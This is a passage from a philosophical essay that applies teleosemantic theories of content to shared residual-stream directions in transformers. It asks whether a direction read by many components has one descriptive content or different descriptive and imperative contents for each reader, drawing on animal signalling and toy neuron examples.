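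Premise 4 has a different problem because a signal usually correlates with many things at once. Baker and colleagues mention cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. If we judge only by the information these cells carry, they represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, and part of a texture. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes a firefly whose flashes carry the information both that a receptive female is present and that a small nutritious insect is present. Other fireflies use the first and predators use the second.

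If we treat everything the signal correlates with as one large content, we can't call any response a mistake without saying what the signal is for. The same problem arises with the animal that can't tell a fly from a speck. But the components that read the signal may use it for different things.

Even if this argument succeeds, it shows only that the direction carries the same description for every component that reads it. It leaves open whether the direction also carries a different instruction for each component.

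### One signal with many uses

Another argument tries to exclude instructions altogether:

1. A signal directs an act only if it is tied to that act.
2. A direction with many readers contributes to many different acts.
3. It is therefore not tied to any of them, and so doesn't direct an act.
4. If such a signal is useful because it corresponds to some state of the world, it describes that state.
5. The direction therefore has a single indicative content.

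This draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny's account of how beliefs could have evolved. The simplest animals have what Sterelny calls detection systems, which link a cue directly to a response. A cockroach runs when hairs on its head detect a gust of air. As Spurrett summarises the account in *The Natural History of Desire*, belief-like states respond to several cues instead of one, and they can lead to a wider range of behaviour than detection systems do, which Sterelny calls *response breadth*. A *decoupled representation* is an internal state that carries information about the world without being tied to a particular response. According to Shea, Sterelny treats response breadth as a useful but fallible sign that a representation is descriptive.

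Shea's example of a signal with many uses is the brain's sense of approximate number. There is good evidence that one area of the parietal cortex registers how many items a person has perceived, whether they are objects, flashes or tones. Shea imagines people who have learned to report the number of objects by pressing a button and the number of tones by moving a slider. He argues that the same activity means "five" in both tasks, rather than "five objects" in one and "five tones" in the other, because this explains how people can compare the number of tones they heard with the number of objects they saw. A separate signal records the kind of item.

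Artiga argues that teleosemantics makes every representation a pushmi-pullyu. This counts against premise 3, because the directive content could be "do act 1 or act 2 or act 3", and so on. Shea replies that such a long disjunction is unlikely to explain why any particular act occurs or succeeds, and that no plausible account of how the system works would include a step that represents it.

Hormones are a more serious counterexample. When the adrenal glands release adrenaline, the heart beats faster, the liver releases glucose and the airways widen. Blood vessels narrow in the skin but widen in many muscles. The glands can't send each tissue a different message, so adrenaline is a broadcast with many different effects. Yet it looks much more like an order to prepare for exertion than like a belief. Shea's reply to Artiga doesn't help here, because the tissues' responses happen together rather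 than as alternatives, and "do all of these" is a definite instruction.

A signal can have many uses because it has many receivers or because one receiver uses it in different ways. Adrenaline has many receivers, but each responds in much the same way every time. The sense of number can lead the same person to do different things, depending on the task. Only this variation within a single receiver is response breadth in Sterelny's sense. Adding more tissues that respond to a hormone doesn't weaken its connection to any one response. If the hormone is present a quarter of the time and each tissue responds when, and only when, it is present, the hormone carries 2 bits in favour of each response.

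The defender could reply that adrenaline describes a state too, since all these responses are useful only if the body is about to exert itself. This seems right, but adrenaline is still an instruction as well. On Millikan's account, it seems to be a pushmi-pullyu representation, which describes a state and directs a response at once. The tissues respond without first combining it with a separate goal, so it isn't purely descriptive. According to Shea, Millikan's test for a pure directive is whether the behaviour stops once the system detects that it has achieved the goal. Adrenaline isn't purely directive either, because the heart speeds up without any check on whether the body is ready.

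To exclude instructions, premise 2 would have to be that each reader's response to the direction varies with that reader's other inputs. This is true of only some directions in trained models, and we can't identify them by counting readers.

### Treating the readers as one receiver

The tissues that respond to adrenaline could also be seen as one receiver, the body, which does one thing: it prepares for exertion. We can apply the same idea to a transformer:

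1. We can treat several components as one receiver if they contribute to the same outcome.
2. All the readers of a direction contribute to the same outcome, a lower loss.
3. We can therefore treat them as one receiver, whose act is the combination of all their responses.
4. A signal with only one receiver can't mean different things to different receivers.
5. The direction therefore has a single content.

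If we treat the readers as a team, as with the two drivers in Zollman's game, we return to Lewis's basic game, where a signal translates equally well as a description or an order. Treating them as a team therefore doesn't tell us what kind of content the direction has.

It is also unclear where the joint act ends. The readers affect other components, which affect others in turn, until the model makes a prediction. If we count all these effects, the joint act is the prediction. A direction that records that a text is in French and one that records a request for a French translation could then both have the content "make French words more likely". Disagreements between readers would also disappear. In the earlier example with invented losses, the unembedding and the head that suppresses copying together reduce the loss only when "love" comes next, so the joint content would be "'love' comes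 next", which omits the head's opposite use of the signal.

Shea makes a related objection using a simplified version of the primate visual system, in which one area processes colour and another processes the motion of small patches of the scene. Both send signals to a third area, which works out how whole surfaces are moving. The colour area also sends signals to the motion area, so its output has two readers. If we treated the colour and motion signals as one input to the third area, we could say only that the input represents an object moving in a certain direction. This would hide the fact that the system solves the problem partly by using colour to judge which patches belong to the same surface.

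Shea instead gives the colour signal one content, a colour-related property of the surface, and this content helps to explain what both readers do with the signal. The example therefore supports the conclusion that a shared signal can have a single content, without treating the two readers as one.

A defender could limit the joint act to the immediate responses of the direct readers, and merge only readers whose effects depend on each other. Path patching could test for that dependence. In the ship example, the ship is safe only if both crew members act correctly. Suppose the captain rings twice for state 2. If either the engineer or the helmsman alone hears three rings, the payoff falls from 1 to 0. If both mishear, it still falls by only 1, although the separate losses add up to 2. Because their effects depend on each other, it makes sense to treat the two as a team and assign the signal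 a content based on their joint act. If the effects of two readers add up, there is less reason to treat them as one.

In a transformer this would be a matter of degree. The prediction loss isn't a simple sum of the components' contributions, so almost any two readers will interact a little.

### A shared condition for success

We can also look for a single content while keeping the readers separate:

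1. A signal describes the state that explains why acting on it succeeds.
2. Several readers can respond differently to a signal and all succeed because of the same state.
3. When they do, that state is the content of the signal for each reader.
4. A direction whose readers share a success condition in this way therefore has a single content.

In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau applies the first premise to vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm. On this view, the alarm is true when that behaviour would be appropriate. If monkeys on the ground run into the trees and monkeys already in the trees stay there, their acts differ, but both succeed because there is a leopard, so the alarm means "leopard" to all of them.

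Training seems to suit this argument, because the gradient that shapes a writer is a sum over all its readers. But a sum can be large without every reader benefiting in the same cases. Suppose the amplitude of a direction is high in recipes, shopping lists and instructions for chemistry experiments, which are equally common. One reader makes units of measurement more likely and another makes words for food more likely. Their effects might be as follows, with positive numbers for a reduction in loss:

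| Type of text | Reader of units | Reader of food words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Chemistry instructions | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Shopping list | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Recipes are the only texts in which both uses work, so "this is a recipe" is the shared success condition. But the totals are positive for all three types of text, so applying Shea and colleagues' definition of functional content to them gives (0.64, 0.09, 0.27), or "recipe, chemistry instructions or shopping list". The shared condition explains why both readers benefit, while the disjunction includes everything that helps keep the direction in use. If the first reader didn't work in recipes, there would be no shared condition, only a disjunction.

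A content based on totals can also depend on how many readers respond in each way. Shea and colleagues discuss a game with three equally likely states, in which the sender uses one signal for states 1 and 2. The receiver responds with act 1 a fraction y of the time and act 2 otherwise. The payoff is 1 for the right act, and the baseline is ⅓. If y is between ⅓ and ⅔, the functional content is "state 1 or state 2", with a weight of 3y − 1 on state 1 and 2 − 3y on state 2. If y is ⅔ or more, the content is "state 1".

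The calculation is the same for a crowd of readers with fixed responses, if each receives a payoff equal to the fraction of the crowd that acted correctly. If 60% of them do act 1, the signal means "state 1 or state 2", with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but if 70% do, it means "state 1". The content of the signal could therefore change even though the sender's rule stayed the same and a particular reader still always did act 2.

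In other cases, the readers share a subject but not a type of content. When a person raises an arm, muscles in the legs and pelvis tense to keep the body balanced, before any sensation from the arm could trigger them. Shea argues that the command to the arm both directs it to rise and informs the systems that control balance that it is about to rise. The command causes the arm to rise through one reader, while the other reader only relies on the arm rising. The balancing response succeeds because the arm rises, but that condition doesn't have to hold independently before the arm can obey.

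A disjunctive content may be a more serious problem than the indeterminacy that some philosophers accept. Bergman (2024) defends some indeterminacy of content as an acceptable feature of teleosemantics. Shea also accepts a little, for example between "most of the dots are red" and "the surface in the middle of the screen is mostly red". Shea's two alternatives are closely related, but a disjunction could be a long list of unrelated states. The list may get longer as a direction gains readers, and it then explains less about any one reader.

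This argument can also lead to a different content from the argument from information, because functional and informational content can differ. Philosophers dispute whether successful behaviour is enough to determine content. Shea argues that a theory of content also needs a condition on the input, such as a correlation between the signal and the state it represents. Millikan replies that the truth of the representations behind a behaviour can explain why it succeeds, without any mention of the natural information they carry.

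### Content that no reader can use yet

Robert Cummins and colleagues reject the assumption that a representation's content depends on how a system uses it. In *Representation and unexploited content* (2006), they define *unexploited content* as content that a representation has but that the system containing it can't currently exploit. They argue that explanations in cognitive science require such content and that teleosemantics can't account for it.

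In *More about Error*, a chapter of an earlier book, Cummins uses the example of Galileo's diagrams, which had time on one axis and velocity on the other, so that the area of a figure represented the distance a body had travelled. When acceleration is constant, the figure is a triangle and its area is easy to calculate. When acceleration varies, one side of the triangle is curved, and the geometry of the time had no way to compare such areas. According to Cummins, the diagram still represented the distance, although nobody could use it to calculate the distance.

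Suppose the amplitude of a direction rises with the number of items in a list. At first, its only reader is a neuron that fires when there are more than five items. Further training adds a second neuron that fires when there are more than eight. If content depends on use, the difference between seven items and nine had no meaning until the second neuron appeared. But if a direction can have content that no reader uses yet, the amplitude could have represented the number of items all along, with each neuron using only part of that content. This would be a strong reason to attribute a single content to the direction itself, because new readers would use content it already had instead of adding to it.

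A theory based on use can allow for some of this. Shea considers someone who learns to report how many items there are but never encounters seven items during training. The brain state for seven still represents seven, because it belongs to a systematic series that the person uses. But Shea doesn't count every pattern in a set of signals as content. Honeybees' dances for similar directions resemble each other, for example, but the bees don't compare dances when deciding where to fly, so the resemblance doesn't represent anything.

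*Representation in large language models* (2025) suggests a weaker requirement than actual use. A system must be *able* to adjust its behaviour to the information in a way relevant to the content. A map of Toronto qualifies if its owner can navigate with it, but not if they can only use it to soak up spilled milk. This requirement still seems to exclude the difference between seven items and nine from the content before the second neuron appears, unless we count what the network could do after more training.

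If we drop the requirement altogether, it is hard to say what a signal represents. Cummins's own theory relies on similarity of structure, as between a map and a city. Shea points out that such similarities are extremely easy to find. Any ten objects, for example, stand in some relation that matches the dominance hierarchy among ten monkeys. An amplitude that rises with the number of items in a shopping list might equally match the length of the text or the total price. David Yates, reviewing Cummins's collection *The World in the Head* in 2012, notes that this theory makes representation ubiquitous because matching structure is everywhere.

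Cummins accepts this and distinguishes the content of a representation from its *target*, which is what a system applies it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the distinction with someone who mistakes a crumpled newspaper for a cat. The content is "cat", but the target is the newspaper. A representation can therefore keep one content while different readers apply it to different targets. One reader might apply a rising amplitude to the number of items and another to the length of the text. The same amplitude could then be accurate for the first reader and inaccurate for the second.

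## Arguments that content is relative to each reader

On Cummins's view, two readers can apply one content to different things. Other philosophers hold that content itself depends on how receivers use a signal, and this leads to an argument that a shared signal has several contents:

1. What a signal means depends on what its receiver does with it.
2. Different receivers do different things with the same signal.
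3. The signal therefore means different things to different receivers.

Premise 2 is too weak to support the conclusion. Receivers can respond differently and still succeed because of the same state, as vervet monkeys do when they hear a leopard alarm. The conclusion follows only if the receivers' responses succeed under different conditions.

### Theories that start from the receiver

When a beaver splashes its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive for cover. On Millikan's theory, the splash means danger because diving helped beavers in the past only when there was danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan held in 1989 that how a system produces mental representations is irrelevant to their content.

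Under the general formula in Papineau's *Teleosemantics*, a receiver responds to a representation R with behaviour B, and its biological purpose is to achieve an end E. R then represents C, the condition that ensures that B achieves E.

Two receivers with different behaviour or different ends can give two different values of C. This could happen in a transformer even though all its components are trained on the same loss, because Papineau also assigns each part of a system its own specific function. The heart's function is to pump blood, and it performs that function even if the lungs fail to put oxygen in the blood. Similarly, a neuron's specific function might be to make French words more likely, whatever the other components do.

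The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses the problem that one animal can contain several consumers of the same signal. A frog's internal signal for prey guides its tongue, but its digestive and circulatory systems also depend on the result. This would make the signal's content ambiguous if these systems need different conditions to do their jobs. The encyclopedia suggests this problem may be one reason Millikan later put less emphasis on consumers.

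Stegmann (2009), in *A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals*, accepts that content is relative to each consumer. On Stegmann's account, consumers alone make something a representation and determine its content, so one trait can mean different things to different consumers.

### An alarm call that a predator hears

When a predator approaches, the white-browed scrubwren, a small bird, trills and other scrubwrens flee. Suppose a hawk also learns to hunt wherever it hears trills. Fleeing is useful to the scrubwrens only if a predator is near, while searching is useful to the hawk only if there are scrubwrens to catch. If a signal's content depends only on its receiver, the trill means "predator" to the scrubwrens and "food" to the hawk. A trill at a harmless pigeon would then be false for the other scrubwrens and true for the hawk.

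In *Signaling without Cooperation*, Artiga uses a real case of eavesdropping to distinguish two versions of Stegmann's view. Male wolf spiders court females by waving and tapping their forelegs, and jumping spiders use this display to find prey. In one version, the display's content depends on which consumer is present. A display that only a jumping spider sees means "food", and one that no animal sees isn't a representation. In the other version, every display has a content for each potential consumer.

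A transformer's own components are always present, so the two versions differ mainly over readers that researchers might add later. If potential readers count, a direction already has a content for every probe that anyone could train on it. That seems like far too many contents, since a probe can pick up almost any correlation.

Artiga defends a stricter theory, which requires sender and receiver to have evolved together, so that the success of each helps to explain the success of the other. Under this theory, the wolf spider's display means only "male willing to mate", even if a jumping spider is the only animal watching. By the same standard, the trill means "predator" and has no separate content for the hawk.

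It isn't always obvious which receivers meet this standard. Predatory fireflies of the genus *Photuris* find *Photinus* fireflies by their courtship flashes. In *Photinus ignitus flash signal patterns and preferences*, Cratsley, Pouliot and colleagues present evidence that both mate choice and predation have exerted selection on the flashes. The predators have therefore influenced the signal, but by making it more dangerous to send.

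Bats may be a different case. *Do courtship flashes of fireflies serve as aposematic signals to insectivorous bats?* reports that captive bats rejected mealworms coated with ground-up fireflies, and that flying bats responded differently to lures depending on their flashes and size. The researchers conclude that the flashes probably warn bats of a bad meal. A warning benefits both the firefly and the bat, so Artiga's condition might allow the flash to have a second content for bats but not for *Photuris*. The difference depends on whether a receiver's response helps to sustain the signal, not just on whether the receiver has influenced it.

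### Imperative for one reader, indicative for another

The trill is a case of two descriptions, but the *kind* of content can also differ between readers. Suppose that the amplitude of a direction is 4 when the text has an open bracket and 0 otherwise, and that two neurons read it:

- Neuron A makes a closing bracket more likely. It multiplies the amplitude by 1 and fires if its total input is above 2. Its other inputs add between −1 and 1, so it fires whenever a bracket is open and never otherwise.
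- Neuron B makes a full stop less likely, so that the bracket closes first. It multiplies the amplitude by 0.5 and fires if its total input is above 3. A second direction adds 2 if the words so far form a complete sentence and 0 if they don't.

| Bracket open? | Sentence complete? | A's response | B's input | B's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fires | 4 | Fires |
| Yes | No | Fires | 2 | Silent |
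| No | Yes | Silent | 2 | Silent |
| No | No | Silent | 0 | Silent |

An amplitude of 4 determines what A does but not what B does, so by the sufficiency test it is imperative for A and indicative for B. An amplitude of 0 keeps both neurons silent, so it is imperative for both. Zollman's criterion also separates the readers. An amplitude of 4 determines both the state and A's response, so it is neutral for A. It determines the state but not B's response, so it is indicative for B.

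The two results are consistent because the sufficiency test always concerns a particular reader. The signal settles one reader's response but not another's.

The two neurons' results both hold every time the amplitude is 4, so neither has to be ruled out. This differs from ordinary ambiguity, where a listener has to work out, for example, whether a speaker used "bank" to mean a riverside or a financial institution. A closer comparison is a version of Millikan's grocery list in which one person shops from the list while another checks it against the contents of a cupboard. The first person uses the list as instructions and the second uses it as a description, and nobody needs to decide which it really is.

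We can best understand the difference as a relation, like being to the left of something. A lamp can be to the left of a sofa and to the right of a door, so "Is the lamp on the left?" has no answer until we specify an object. The answer is then a plain fact about the room. Similarly, "Is this direction imperative?" would have no answer until we specified a reader, and the answer would then depend on the network's weights, not on anyone's interpretation.

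The example doesn't show that the two neurons need different descriptions. Both responses are useful only when a bracket is open, so "a bracket is open" could be correct for both, with an additional instruction for A. Cases more like the wrens and the hawk are needed to show that a signal can describe different things to different readers.

The comparison with a lamp also has a limit, because a description can be false and a lamp's position relative to a sofa can't. Most objections to relative content concern error.

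### Too many contents

If each reader gives a signal its own content, a write by a first-layer head in GPT-2 small could have about 37,000 contents, one for each component that receives it. Adding a probe would create another without changing the network.

A relativist can reduce the number of contents a signal has by counting conditions instead of readers. If 500 neurons all benefit only when a bracket is open, one description covers them all. The relativist can also exclude readers that didn't shape the writer, much as the definition of functional content by Shea and colleagues excludes eavesdroppers. Probes then add no content, and neither do components that only pick up a little of an unrelated direction.

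This restriction won't always leave a single content, because A and B both still count if training adapted the writer to both. It may also exclude a reader that people rely on. Suppose a company uses a probe to detect when its model is about to delete files, and the probe raises a false alarm. On the restricted view, the direction has no content for the probe, so it can't have been false for the probe. But the probe's output is itself a signal to the company's staff, and that signal was false, so we can still describe the mistake as one in the probe's output rather than in the residual stream.

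We can count either neurons or layers as readers. A relativist can consistently accept contents for both, just as a lamp can be to the left of a bookcase and of each book in it, but the number of contents then depends partly on how finely we describe the network.

### Errors for some readers and not others

If a signal's content depended only on what its reader does now, the signal could never be false. If a neuron started firing for square brackets as well as round ones, the signal would come to mean "a bracket of either kind". Consumer-based theories avoid this by basing content on the conditions under which past responses succeeded. Papineau imagines monkeys that call "eagle" so readily that almost all their alarms are false. The call still means "eagle", because looking up has only ever helped when there was an eagle. For a neuron, the corresponding history is its training.

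Each reader can therefore have a definite standard of error, but the standards may conflict. In the example with invented losses, the functional content of the direction for "love" was "'love' comes next" for the unembedding and "'love' doesn't come next" for head 10.7. Exactly one of these is true whenever the signal occurs, so the signal is always false for one of the two readers. This is hard to accept if falsehood means that something has gone wrong, because the head and the unembedding together predict the next word better than the unembedding alone.

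We might avoid this by saying the signal has a different content for the head, such as "the prediction of 'love' is too confident". That can be true even when "love" comes next, and it fits what the head does. But it describes what the unembedding would do with the signal, so the signal's content for the head would depend on the unembedding.

Relative content also makes it harder to describe a writer's mistake. If the writer produces an amplitude of 4 when no bracket is open, we would like to say that it wrote "a bracket is open" when none was. A relativist may have to say instead that it gave B false information and A a bad instruction. With hundreds of readers, the description of one mistake could become very long.

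When all the readers depend on the same condition, the relativist can also give the signal a single description. When they don't, a single description may be misleading. On Papineau's account, the writer's function is to produce the signal when the condition its reader depends on holds. Two readers that depend on different conditions would give the writer two functions, and the writer can't fulfil both when only one condition holds. The problem is then that the two readers share a direction, and a second direction would fix it.

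Withrington argues in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* that the benefit to receivers gives implausible contents by itself, and that whatever a signal represents must also be among the normal causes of the sender's signalling. Those causes are the same for every receiver, which limits how much the signal's content can differ between them. An approaching predator causes the wren to trill, but the prospect of a meal for the hawk doesn't, so the trill doesn't represent food.

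For "love", Withrington's condition would exclude both functional contents, because the next word can't cause an earlier write. The content would have to be about the preceding text, perhaps that it makes "love" a likely word. Both readers could rely on that. This result is attractive, but it contradicts premise 1, because the content no longer depends only on the receivers.

### Building one content from several

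Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, proposes combining the possible contents of a signal instead of choosing between them. In Martínez's example, a creature called Democritus has a brain mechanism that switches on when something orange and round is nearby, causing Democritus to eat it. Most such things are peaches. The mechanism's state could mean "something orange and round", "a peach" or "food".

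Natural selection doesn't settle whether the mechanism detects peaches or orange, round things. Suppose that Democritus's ancestors met 100 orange, round things, of which 80 were peaches that each added 5 units of fitness and 20 were other things that each removed 1 unit. If the mechanism detects peaches, it had 80 successes and 20 false alarms, for a total gain of 380. If it detects orange, round things, it had 100 successes with an average gain of 3.8, for the same total.

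Martínez's solution has three steps:

1. Take properties that explain why the mechanism was useful, such as being orange and being nutritious.
2. Find the process in the world that keeps these properties together. Here it is the reproduction of peaches.
3. Add every other property that the process keeps together with them. The resulting kind is the content.

Several processes may keep the same properties together, so Martínez chooses the most specialised one, which is the one that keeps the fewest other properties with them. The content of Democritus's state is "there is a peach here", so the state is false if a cardboard orange triggers it.

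Martínez applies this procedure to a creature with one use for the signal, but it could also combine the conditions that several readers need. In the recipe example, units of measurement and words for food occur together because people write recipes, so the direction would mean "this is a recipe". This is more informative than "recipe, chemistry instructions or shopping list". It also makes the signal false in chemistry instructions, even though the reader of units benefits there.

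The procedure works less well if a direction's uses are unrelated. Suppose the amplitude is high both in Korean text and in lists of chess moves, and different neurons use it in each case. No ordinary process keeps Korean and chess moves together, so there is no common kind to be the direction's content.

### Several contents that all belong to the signal

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, sees no need to reduce a signal's possible contents to one. A frog's signal for prey could mean "a small dark moving thing", "a fly" or "food". Philosophers have argued about this for decades without agreeing on what a correct theory should predict. Bergman explains the disagreement by arguing that each answer identifies a real standard for the signal, because each condition helps explain why the frog's ancestors survived. The possible contents are still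 limited, since nothing about that history supports "an airgun pellet".

On this view, the signal itself has several contents, whereas a relativist assigns each content to a signal paired with a reader. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, compares the contents to a mosaic of norms. A signal can meet some of these norms and not others, so it can be correct in one respect and incorrect in another. If the frog snaps at a drifting speck, the signal is correct that a small dark thing is present but incorrect that the thing is food.

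The contents Bergman discusses are compatible because flies are small, dark and edible. Bergman accepts that a signal couldn't indicate both that an insect is passing and that no insect is passing, and argues that teleosemantics doesn't produce such pairs, but it can when a signal has several readers. In the example with "love", the signal raises to 70% the probability that "love" comes next, so it can't also be evidence that "love" doesn't come next. If we keep both functional contents, it seems better to make each relative to its reader than to attribute both to the signal.

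In other cases, having more readers may make content more definite. Bergman argues that a belief has a single content because every use a person makes of it depends on the same condition for success. Someone who believes that a shop is open may go there, send a friend or cancel an online order, and all of these depend on the shop being open. Each further use rules out contents that matter only to some of the others. The same could happen with a direction if its readers all depend on the same condition for success.

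### One description with several instructions

Alternatively, only the imperative content could be relative to the reader. The direction for brackets would then mean "a bracket is open" for both neurons, and for A it would also mean "make a closing bracket more likely." This keeps a common standard of truth, so we can state a writer's mistake once for all readers. It also explains why the sufficiency test gives different results for the two neurons.

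If Artiga is right that teleosemantics makes every representation a pushmi-pullyu, which both describes and instructs, then B also receives an instruction, such as "make a full stop less likely if the sentence is complete". Each reader would have its own instruction, and the sufficiency test would only distinguish simple instructions from conditional ones.

Ward (2026) raises a different problem by arguing that directive content helps to explain behaviour when a state can bring about an outcome through different behaviours. A desire for water, for example, can lead someone to turn on a tap or walk to a stream. Neuron A does the same thing every time, so calling its input an instruction may add little to a description of its weights. The case for calling it an instruction would be stronger if silencing A led other readers of the direction to close the bracket in some other way, but the instruction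 would then apply to the readers as a group, not to A alone.

The main weakness of this position is that it requires a description that suits every reader. Such a description exists for the brackets, and perhaps for the recipes, but not for "love", because its functional contents have nothing in common.

### Changing the direction for one reader

These views all agree about how a reader will respond if an experimenter changes the direction for that reader alone, because its response depends on its weights. They differ about when the response should be useful. An experimenter could use path patching to remove the direction from A's input in many texts and measure how the prediction loss changes, then do the same for B. If the loss rises, the direction was helping that reader. The views lead us to expect different patterns:

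| View | Does the direction ever help one reader and harm the other? | Are there texts in which it helps both? |
|---|---|---|
| One description with several instructions | No | Yes |
| One content built from several (Martínez) | Sometimes | Yes, and one process explains why the readers' conditions occur together |
| Several contents that belong to the signal (Bergman) | Sometimes | Yes |
| Content relative to each reader | Possibly | Not necessarily |

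The direction for brackets should fit the first row. When a bracket is open, the signal helps A and either helps B or leaves it silent. If the writer makes a mistake, the signal harms A and either harms B or leaves it silent. The recipe example fits both the second and third rows. Patching alone couldn't decide between them, because the difference depends on why the readers' conditions occur together in the world. The "love" example fits only the last row.

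The relativist view is compatible with every pattern of results, so this experiment can't refute it. It gains support only where the other views fail, and it would be a poor default if most shared directions had a common condition.

It is also unclear whether the patched input is a signal with the same content as the original, because no writer produced it for that text. A similar question arises with *Photuris* fireflies, whose females imitate the flashes of *Photinus* females and eat the males that approach. Stegmann uses this case against the requirement that sender and receiver cooperate, since the imitation seems to mean "female willing to mate" although it benefits only the predator. Artiga gives two possible replies. The males may be mistaking the imitation for a signal, or it may have the same content as the original because it is a copy.

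If we accept the second reply, a vector that an experimenter copies from the writer's output on another text keeps its content, and is false if that content doesn't fit the new text. This is less clear for a vector that the experimenter has amplified far beyond anything the writer produces. On the consumer-based view, a vector's origin doesn't matter, so the reader's history of successful use determines what both vectors mean.
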